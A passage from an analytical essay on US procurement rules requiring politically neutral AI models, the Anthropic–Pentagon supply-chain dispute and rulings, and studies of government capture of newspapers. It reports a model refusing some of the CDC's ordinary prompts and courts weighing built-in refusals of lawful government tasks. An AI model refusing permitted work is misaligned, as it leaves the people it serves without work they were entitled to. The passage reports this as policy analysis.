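| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the model follows the Unbiased AI Principles | Ensure that it follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
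| Partisan judgements | Banned, with DEI named as a dogma | Banned, with DEI no longer named | No ban |
| Government tests | At any time, using benchmarks it need not reveal | The same, but it must reveal them if it cites bias to justify a penalty | Right kept, including tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
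| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further than the order. It banned partisan judgements in outputs without the exception for ones the user requests, so read literally it could have covered a model trained to write persuasive essays on demand. It barred a model from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though it did not require the vendor to retrain the model for this. It also required vendors, when asked, to carry out "to the maximum extent possible" any AI directive that OMB issued during the contract. A future OMB director could have used that to change a contract's political terms after the vendor had signed it.

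Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* pointed out that the draft's neutrality rule was in tension with its truthfulness requirement. If an official asks what experiments have found about racial discrimination in hiring, an accurate summary may well use concepts that the executive order classes as DEI.

In June, GSA issued a revised draft that dropped the ban on refusals and no longer named DEI. But Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, identify neutrality as the one area where the new draft was stricter. Vendors now had to "ensure" compliance, so trying to comply was not enough. According to the law firm Venable (2026), which quotes the draft, vendors must not embed partisan judgements through methods including training data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts. The draft therefore explicitly covered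 parts of the model that the public also uses. It did soften the penalties, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination among the new protections for contractors.

GSA received more than 75 comments on the rule, and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell to the government, told GSA that contractors in some roles "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The coalition was right about this, though its members have an obvious interest in lighter terms. A reseller doesn't control how a developer trains its model, and even the developer can't rule out an occasional slanted answer.

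GSA removed the ban on partisan judgements and most mentions of the Unbiased AI Principles from the final text, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that works as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, adds that the clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service.

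The clause no longer lists the Unbiased AI Principles, but vendors must still hand over documents and testing methods tied to them on request. Vendors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs. The duty of "reasonable efforts" covers how they "design, train, and configure" the model, so it still applies to training shared by the government and public versions.

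GSA intended the data rules in the drafts to keep government information confidential, but they could also have limited officials' influence on the models the public uses. Both the March and June versions barred vendors from using government data, including officials' prompts and the model's replies, to improve their models. The March draft extended this to official feedback that contained such data. If an official complained about an answer and attached the conversation, the developer could not lawfully have trained its public model on that conversation. This protection would have been incomplete, because a researcher could write a similar question from scratch and train on that.

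### The Pentagon and the Energy Department

In early 2026, the Pentagon defined responsible AI partly as AI free of "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with its answers, and planned contract language permitting "any lawful use", according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that objectivity is much harder to define and measure than the directive suggests. In *Tech leader*, he asks what objectivity would mean for a model that recommends which targets to attack first.

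The Pentagon issued detailed guidance on October 20, 2026, giving its buyers three templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The office that needs the model uses the first to select which disclosures to require. The second lists the documents bidders must submit, and the third provides wording for the contract. John Tenaglia, the official who issued the templates, said compliance with the White House directives was mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the language. The Army and the Navy could therefore end up with different political terms for the same model.

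The Energy Department had already written a full clause in May. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) says a model must not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". This is the best wording in any of these documents, because it doesn't single out one ideology as the problem, would protect the opposition as much as the government, and describes something a tester can look for. It is also stricter than the order in one respect, since a vendor couldn't comply just by disclosing how its model leans. The clause allows a slant only when the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

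The department drafted the testing provision less carefully. Vendors must run bias tests on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which makes it hard to tell whether the vendor or the government writes the questions.

### One contract, step by step

Suppose a developer sells the Energy Department an assistant that answers questions about energy policy. The developer hands over its acceptable use policy, a description of the model's abilities and limits, a data card and a user guide, and sets up a way to report bad answers. The department then asks for the system prompt and the results of the political tests.

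The developer has run 200 pairs of prompts, each with one request to argue for fossil fuels and one to argue for renewables. (The numbers are invented.) Its grader, a second model that scores the answers, rated the two answers about equal in 170 pairs. In the other 30, it rated the case for renewables better 24 times and the case for fossil fuels better 6 times. The developer reports that 85% of the pairs were even-handed. An official replies that where the answers differed, they favoured renewables four to one. Both are correct, and the clause sets no threshold for deciding whether the slant is "systematic".

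The official also complains that the assistant gives a plain yes when somebody asks whether emissions from coal plants warm the climate. The official's administration is promoting coal, and the official considers that answer partisan framing. The developer replies that the truth-seeking principle requires it. The developer's argument is much stronger, but the clause doesn't rank truth above neutrality where an official believes they conflict.

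If the department "reasonably determines" that the developer has materially failed to comply, it can send a written notice. The developer then has a fixed period to carry out, at its own expense, a corrective plan acceptable to the department. If that fails, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the service, record the failure in the developer's performance history or end the contract. The record may hurt the developer most, because other agencies can consult it when choosing suppliers.

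The simplest remedy for the first complaint is a line in the department's system prompt asking for equally strong arguments on each side, which would not change the public app. But the clause also lists model adjustments as a possible remedy, and if several agencies sent similar notices, the developer might decide to retrain the model once for everyone. Retraining it to argue equally well for both sides would arguably improve the public version, but retraining it to hedge about coal would make that version worse. The developer could log both changes as "neutrality fixes".

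The dispute would at least leave written records. The developer would have the department's notice and its own corrective plan, and it would have to give the department advance written notice of any material change likely to affect neutrality. An auditor could compare the dates of these documents with changes in the public model, if given access to them.

Under GSA's final clause, the official would have a weaker case, because the vendor only has to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. The agency could still run its own test and suspend the assistant. If it then terminated a $400,000 order for cause, decommissioning would cost the developer at most $100,000, a quarter of the order's value. Hickok reports that xAI offered Grok to agencies for 42 cents each, which would put the cap at about 10 cents. A developer with such a deal would worry more about losing its place in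 government than about the money.

### Are the rules reasonable?

Civil servants work for people of every party, so an agency has good reason to want an assistant that doesn't campaign. The complaint behind the order also had some basis, since several studies found that earlier models leaned left. The order requires OMB to allow for technical limits and give vendors latitude, and most of the minimum paperwork already exists. Many of the order's critics would probably have found little wrong with the Energy Department's clause if a Democratic administration had written it.

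The most serious objection is that officials would decide what the rules' terms mean. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. McSherry worries that officials could refuse to work with a company because they label some content ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks that even "accuracy" and "objectivity" leave officials some room to pressure vendors, though less than the drafts did.

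Defenders of the rules fairly point out that contracts are full of general words like "reasonable", that every buyer judges what it has bought, and that federal agencies can usually stop buying a product for their own convenience without giving a political reason. But a vague standard is more dangerous when officials use it to judge how a chatbot describes the president's policies, because they work for the president. A department that decides its trucks are unreliable has no such political stake in the answer.

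Hickok, by contrast, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves, and notes that an earlier OMB memo required independent evaluation of AI systems, which M-26-04 doesn't mention. This criticism is compatible with McSherry's. The vendor wants to pass and the official may want a particular answer, so neither should be the only judge. An outside tester with published questions and a stated pass mark would largely meet both objections. Developers could train for published questions, but the tester could hold some back until after each round.

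On balance, GSA's retreat is good for the public. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed it and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. But GSA can't repeal the executive order, which still requires agencies to buy only models that follow its principles. An agency that finds GSA's wording too weak could also add its own terms, as the Energy Department has.

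### Enforcement so far

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking were "pretty harsh". According to Hickok, the administration had not imposed any by late March 2026. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had complained to OMB that Grok broke the order. It cited Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent doubts about the Holocaust death toll. The administration kept expanding Grok's use, including on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform.

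In March it was still early to judge the agencies, because their deadline for updating their procedures had passed only two weeks before. But the examples are hard to reconcile with either principle, and the complaint gave officials a clear reason to investigate. If an agency later penalises a developer for a left-leaning model, the obvious comparison will be how that agency treated Grok.

### Other governments

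China directly regulates the political content of generative AI services offered to its public. Its Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. These rules apply whether or not the state buys anything, and they require developers to favour a particular ideology. The US rules prescribe no ideology, and a developer can avoid them by not selling to the government, although that option is less useful to a company that depends on federal goodwill for other reasons.

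US states could also set political terms, through their own purchasing or by regulation, and federal buyers could find out. Under M-26-04, an agency can ask a vendor what it changed to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", which includes US states as well as foreign governments. GSA's March draft would have required every vendor to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether it had made such changes. A developer that adjusted its model to satisfy a state run by one party might then have to explain the adjustment to a federal agency run by the other.

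## How far may a government use contracts to influence what a model says?

A developer that objected to a contract's political terms could challenge them under the First Amendment, which stops US federal and state governments from abridging speech. Broadly, a government may specify what it buys, but it may not use a contract to control what the supplier says elsewhere. Courts can apply that rule fairly easily to a firm that collects rubbish, but less easily to a developer that sells the same model to the government and the public.

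### Where the rule comes from

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. The government could pay for one kind of advice and not another, and clinics could still discuss abortion in separate programmes they funded themselves. The case concerned grants, but the reasoning seems at least as strong for purchases, since a buyer has to be able to specify what it wants.

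The Court set a limit in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement because a group can't profess a belief only when it spends the government's money, so the condition also controlled what the group said in the rest of its work. The justices admitted that it is hard to separate conditions that define a programme from those that control speech outside it, since a government can define a programme broadly enough to include almost any condition.

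In 1996 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about retaliation against government contractors. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, a Kansas rubbish hauler said the county had ended his contract because he criticised its board. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, a towing company said an Illinois city had stopped calling it after its owner refused to give to the mayor's campaign and backed the opponent. The Court held that contractors can sue over such treatment, though judges may have to weigh the contractor's rights against the government's interests as a buyer. In *Umbehr* it did not decide whether firms bidding for their first contract have the same protection.

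*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerns government pressure on a speaker through third parties. The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator had pushed insurers to stop doing business with it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker but may not coerce other companies into punishing it. The same objection would apply if an official threatened a developer's cloud provider over answers the developer's chatbot gave.

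### Three terms an agency might try

Suppose an agency requires a system prompt, for its own staff only, that tells the assistant to present both sides of policy disputes. This is almost certainly lawful, because the agency is deciding how its own tool behaves. The First Amendment probably wouldn't stop the agency from requiring a slanted prompt either, since governments may choose their own messages. Any restriction on slanted prompts would have to come from other laws, such as the limits on campaigning by federal employees.

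A contract that also required the developer's public app to describe the president's policies favourably would regulate speech outside the deal, as the prostitution pledge did, because the agency isn't buying that app. The developer would still have to persuade a court that a chatbot's answers count as its own speech, or at least reflect its editorial choices, and that legal question is not settled.

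If an agency cancelled a contract because the developer's founder had endorsed the opposition, *Umbehr* and *O'Hare* would apply directly. But the motive would be hard to prove, because officials can usually find another reason to drop a supplier. The contractor has to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the cancellation, and the government can still win by showing that it would have cancelled anyway.

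### Why shared weights blur the line

An agency can affect the public model without mentioning it, by setting terms for training that the government and public versions share, as GSA's final clause does. The agency could say that it is only specifying a product, just as a buyer who asks for vans with better brakes isn't regulating other people's vans, even if the maker fits the same brakes to all of them. The developer could reply that brakes aren't speech, and that it can't confine the term to the contract without building a second model.

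A court might therefore ask whether a second model is realistic, much as the Court in *Rust* relied on the clinics' freedom to run separate programmes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, contains evidence for both answers. Anthropic has supplied dedicated models called Claude Gov to national security users since March 2025, so a developer can keep a government model separate from its commercial one. But in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners found a fix.

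If a second model would cost more than the contract brings in, the developer could turn down the contract. Courts generally treat that as a fair choice when the term concerns only what the government is buying. A developer that wants the work, however, will probably retrain the model that everyone uses. A clause that sets standards only for the delivered model would probably survive a challenge even if it had this effect, so the First Amendment gives the public little protection from a shift in the public model made because one model is cheaper than two. A clause that forbade a separate government version, or let officials test the public app, would be much easier to attack.

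### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and strike it without a human decision.

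In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons alone, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with Americans' data. The Pentagon held that a vendor should not have a veto over lawful military decisions.

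The argument was also public. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for firm limits on the abuse of AI by democracies. The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every Pentagon contract for AI services to include the "any lawful use" term. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel firms to supply the military. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

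The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". After the announcement, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

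### Why there are two court cases

Hegseth's decision relied on two statutes, as the trade group CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. A company can challenge a designation made under Section 3252 in a federal trial court, but only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review one made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9. Its trial court case, in California, also challenged Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

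The courts disagreed from the start. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that, as a result, Anthropic lost its Pentagon work but could keep serving other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

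### The California ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything without a trial because she found that the important facts were not in dispute. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in their posts, and Michael's memo said that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

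The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. She also thought officials had not behaved as if they really feared sabotage. They had considered declaring the company essential to national defence a few days earlier, kept negotiating with it afterwards, and later discussed working with it on its new Mythos model.

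Judge Lin treated the measures as an exercise of the government's general power over companies, so she did not give the government the extra leeway that *Umbehr* allows a buyer. A buyer can end a contract, but Hegseth had told thousands of other firms to stop dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. Lin held that Anthropic would win even if the government had that leeway. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer was reluctant to say yes or no.

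She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She read this as covering secret attacks, not open disagreement over contract terms. The government no longer argued that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation. The Pentagon tests each new version before installing it, and Anthropic has no access to the model after that. The government still worried that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but any software supplier could do that.

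Lin held that Anthropic should also have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling still lets the Pentagon choose another supplier and end Anthropic's contracts by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The government won the other case on September 25. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had good grounds to consider Claude a national security risk. Those grounds came largely from how Anthropic builds the model. It trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a constitution containing broader values. The majority found that built-in restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped Claude from doing what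 government users asked. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed.

The majority did not require hostile intent. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. According to CCIA, the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. On that reading, a restriction can create a supply-chain risk even if the developer announces it openly and has good reasons for it.

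The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes a serious argument for this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. A vendor's power to withhold or alter a critical technology can endanger an operation even if the vendor never means to sabotage it. If software refuses a commander's order in the middle of a mission, it matters little to the commander whether the refusal was principled. But the facts in Lin's ruling make the danger look smaller. The CDC refusals came from the commercial model, and Anthropic's ban on the two military uses was a contract term that the company had no technical means to enforce. The doubt about the overseas operation arose from an Anthropic executive's comment to a vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

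Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the law's wording and history that Congress had meant it for "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. She objected that the majority's definition would automatically make a supply-chain risk of any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Henderson has the better reading of "manipulate", which ends a list that starts with sabotage. The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in this law and "an adversary" in the other law.

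Henderson did not decide the First Amendment question, because she thought the statute gave the Pentagon no authority to act. The majority rejected the retaliation claim. In the passage that Eugene Volokh quotes in Reason, Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed it, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon had given it a contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when he refused the term, so Katsas concluded that the dispute was about a contract. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

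### How far the rulings conflict

Both courts drew conclusions about motive from the timing of the punishment, which came a day after Amodei criticised the government and refused the contract term in a single public statement. Lin noted that the restrictions were old and linked the punishment to the criticism, while Katsas noted that the criticism was not new and linked the punishment to the refusal. Because Amodei did both at once, the timing can't show which of them caused the punishment.

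The scope of each measure is better evidence of whether the government was retaliating. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems and those of its contractors, the measure the D.C. Circuit reviewed, but not why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why a firm that sells boots to the army should cancel its Claude subscription. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for those wider measures, and the government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial dealings. But the two courts disagree about the designation itself, which Lin also considered retaliatory.

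Neither ruling overturns the other, because the courts belong to different circuits and reviewed different statutes. The government had already appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

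### What this means for political answers

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for more purposes, but it did not ask Anthropic to change what Claude says about political topics such as tariffs or elections, so the case is not evidence that the administration has tried to slant a public model. The speech both courts considered was Anthropic's own advocacy, and neither had to decide whether a government may require politically neutral answers.

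The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still matter in a dispute over political answers. If a developer refused a term on how its model discusses the president, officials could say they dropped the developer because of the contract and not because of its opinions. The developer would have a separate argument if the term covered its public model, because the 2013 decision bars the government from imposing such a condition at all. Anthropic couldn't make that argument about a term covering the Pentagon's own use of Claude.

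The majority also counted values trained into Claude among the restrictions that can make a product risky. A model trained to refuse to write party propaganda would also decline a government user's request. The majority's definition of "manipulate" doesn't clearly rule out calling that a national security risk, though doing so would be a stretch, and the law requires a written finding that exclusion is necessary.

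The dispute shows that refusing a term can put far more revenue at risk than the contract is worth. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its Pentagon award was worth at most $100 million a year, so the estimated loss was at least 20 times what the contract could bring in that year. Even after the D.C. Circuit upheld only the narrower exclusion, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

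The actual damage was much smaller than the estimate, partly because Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month. The government cited Anthropic's growing revenue as proof that the label had done little harm, but Lin replied that figures from after her March order were weak evidence of what would have happened without it. Another developer might not want to depend on getting such an order in time or having enough money to wait for one.

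These protections also work only if the supplier is willing to sue. A developer that quietly accepts a term has no dispute to bring to court, and its users would struggle to bring a case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users who said officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts lacked standing to sue, because they hadn't shown that the officials were responsible for the removals. People who suspected that a chatbot's answers had softened under government pressure would have to prove a similar link, usually without seeing the contract.

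## What happened when newspapers and broadcasters depended on government favour?

Government influence is easier to trace in newspapers than in chatbots, because anyone can reread an old front page and a few governments' payments to the press have become public. Papers in Argentina and Hungary covered corruption less when they received more government money, and a spy chief in Peru paid television owners for their silence. But in the United States between 1869 and 1928, the party in power had almost no measurable effect on the press.

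### Government advertising and corruption coverage

Governments buy advertising space to publish tenders and public notices and to promote their own achievements. In Argentina, the national news agency, Télam, placed most of these ads. It answered directly to the president's office and rarely used competitive bidding, so officials could reward one paper with ads and deprive another of revenue.

Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, compared government advertising spending with the front pages of Argentina's four main newspapers from 1998 to 2007. A research assistant measured how much of each day's front page dealt with corruption in the administration then in office, then added up the results for each month. A newspaper that gave a tenth of its front page to a scandal on ten days in a month would score one front page. Poder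 Ciudadano, a transparency group whose board included Di Tella for part of the period, got the spending figures from the government through a formal request. The figures didn't cover the first two years, so the researchers estimated spending for those years from the ad space in sample issues.

Their basic equation is

$$F_{jm} = \alpha A_{jm} + \theta_j + \phi_m + \mu_{jm}$$

where $F_{jm}$ is the number of front pages that newspaper $j$ gave to government corruption in month $m$, and $A_{jm}$ is what the government spent on advertising there, in millions of pesos. The term $\theta_j$ allows for each paper's usual interest in scandal, $\phi_m$ for how much scandal there was to report that month, and $\mu_{jm}$ for everything else. If $\alpha$ is negative, papers covered corruption less when they received more.

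The estimate of $\alpha$ was about −2. Some of that was political affinity, since a left-wing president may advertise in a left-wing paper that would have been lenient with him anyway. To remove this effect, the researchers gave each paper a separate average under each of the four presidents, and $\alpha$ shrank to −0.87. Affinity accounted for more than half of the link, but within a single presidency the same paper still gave corruption less space in the months when it got more money. A rise of one standard deviation in advertising, or 260,000 pesos, went with 0.23 fewer front pages on corruption that month.

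The link disappeared for scandals about the police, the church and trade unions, which suggests that the papers hadn't simply lost interest in scandal. Advertising also didn't reliably predict whether a paper broke a story or how slowly it followed a rival's. The papers reported the scandals but gave them less space. If a chatbot shifted in the same way, it would still answer every question about the president accurately, and a tester who counted only refusals and false statements would miss the change.

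Di Tella and Franceschelli acknowledge that they found a correlation, which could have other explanations. A government may not want its ads next to corruption stories, or a big scandal may sell so many papers that private advertisers fill the space. When the researchers split the data, the link was statistically clear for only two of the four papers and one of the four presidents, Néstor Kirchner, though the other presidents had fewer months of data. Their method would also miss a bias that all four papers shared.

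Individual cases in Argentina look less ambiguous. In December 2002 the newspaper *Río Negro* reported on a bribery scandal that implicated the governor of Neuquén province, and the province withdrew nearly all its advertising that month. In 2007 Argentina's Supreme Court ruled that this had violated the paper's right to free speech. The magazine *Noticias* sued after the national government denied it advertising, and its editor said that private advertising then fell by half while circulation grew. Anthropic's business customers similarly worried about being associated with a company the government had punished.

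The Hungarian evidence is stronger because outlets changed owners or political allegiance on known dates. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) compared where state-owned companies, such as the national lottery, and private companies advertised. Private advertisers want to reach customers, so their choices show roughly how valuable an outlet's audience was. Much of the story concerns Lajos Simicska, a media investor and former roommate of Viktor Orbán, the prime minister at the time.

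| Event | State-owned companies' advertising | Corruption coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Simicska's business partner bought *Metropol*, a free tabloid, in 2011 | *Metropol*'s share of their newspaper advertising went from 20% to 50% in a month | The paper covered little politics |
| Simicska and Orbán fell out in February 2015 | The share going to Simicska's two dailies fell from 60% to 20% | Rose by 1.25 percentage points in his main daily, compared with another right-wing daily |
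| A group linked to the central bank governor bought the news site Origo in 2016 | Origo's share rose by 49 to 61 percentage points more than among private companies | Fell by 1.65 percentage points, compared with its main rival |

Private companies changed their advertising very little after any of these events. Only a few per cent of all articles dealt with corruption, so shifts in coverage that look small are proportionally large. After the quarrel, Simicska's main daily gave corruption about 70% more space than the other right-wing daily did.

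*Metropol*'s readers, who picked it up in underground stations, can't have changed enough in one month to explain the jump in advertising. Shared values don't explain the pattern well either, because Simicska's group had also bought several billboard companies, and billboards have no editorial line to support. After Orbán's party won the 2010 election, these companies' share of state-owned companies' billboard advertising rose from 30% to over 80%.

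Money and ownership often changed at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Simicska might have turned on Orbán after their quarrel even if the advertising had continued, and several of his top journalists resigned that day. Origo's new owners may have wanted gentler coverage for their own reasons. The coverage results also come from only three newspapers and two websites. In the version published in *Econometrica*, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) used an economic model to separate owners' beliefs from the exchange of favours, and concluded that both mattered. They also found that targeted advertising makes owning media more profitable for investors who already support the government. AI contracts could favour like-minded developers in the same way.

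Origo began to change before the sale, while the Hungarian arm of the German telephone company Telekom still owned it. In August 2014, allegedly under government pressure, Telekom replaced the site's editor after Origo investigated a government scandal. State-owned companies then advertised there more, and its corruption coverage fell by half a percentage point relative to its rival's.

The 2017 version also estimates the transaction cost $\tau$ in Besley and Prat's model of media capture. It finds that giving a friendly outlet one dollar of advertising cost the Hungarian government about $1.90, because the ads reached the wrong people. That is close to the $\tau = 2$ in the earlier worked example, and it evidently wasn't high enough to stop the government.

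### What television owners charged in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's secret police in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels. He kept receipts and filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses his records to compare the bribes. Montesinos paid a channel owner about 100 times what he paid a judge or a politician. One channel's bribe was five times the total for all the opposition politicians. McMillan and Zoido infer that the news media were the strongest check on his power, since he paid the most to remove it.

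Another reason television would cost more is that Montesinos could not substitute one channel for another. In Congress he needed only a majority, so if one member asked too much he could try another. Each channel owner, however, could hold out for a high price, as Besley and Prat's model predicts. In September 2000 Canal N, a small cable channel that Montesinos had not bought, broadcast a video of him handing cash to an opposition congressman. The larger channels could no longer ignore the story, and Fujimori was out of office by the end of November.

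The records are unusually direct evidence of motive, which can only be inferred in the Argentine and Hungarian studies. The size of a bribe shows what Montesinos thought silence was worth, and perhaps how well the owner bargained, but not how much the news changed or whether Montesinos overpaid. Peru is also an extreme case, and few governments would film themselves bribing an AI developer.

### Where the party in power made little difference

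American newspapers in the late nineteenth century seem to have been vulnerable to government influence, because many openly supported the Republicans or the Democrats and state governments had printing contracts to hand out. In *Do Newspapers Serve the State?*, Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues (2014) tested whether a party's newspapers did better when the party controlled the state. They looked at newspaper openings and closures, circulation, prices, number of pages and content from 1869 to 1928.

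The study compared states where control of the governorship or legislature changed with states where it didn't. If government favour mattered, Republican papers should have gained ground in a state after Republicans took over, compared with Republican papers elsewhere. The study also looked at very close elections. A state where the Republican candidate for governor won by half a percentage point is probably much like one where the Republican lost by half a point, apart from who holds the office, so any later difference between their newspapers is likely to come from the result.

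Neither method found that the party in power affected the balance between Republican and Democratic papers. In the published version, Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues (2015) report that their estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest effects, so poor data don't explain the result. They also found little influence where the political stakes were high or where newspapers had less commercial revenue at stake.

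The one exception was the South during Reconstruction, the years after the Civil War when Republicans governed many of the defeated states. Republican papers there had few likely customers because most white readers and businesses supported the Democrats, and most freed people had never been allowed to learn to read. The papers depended heavily on government printing, which made them vulnerable when Democrats took back the state governments.

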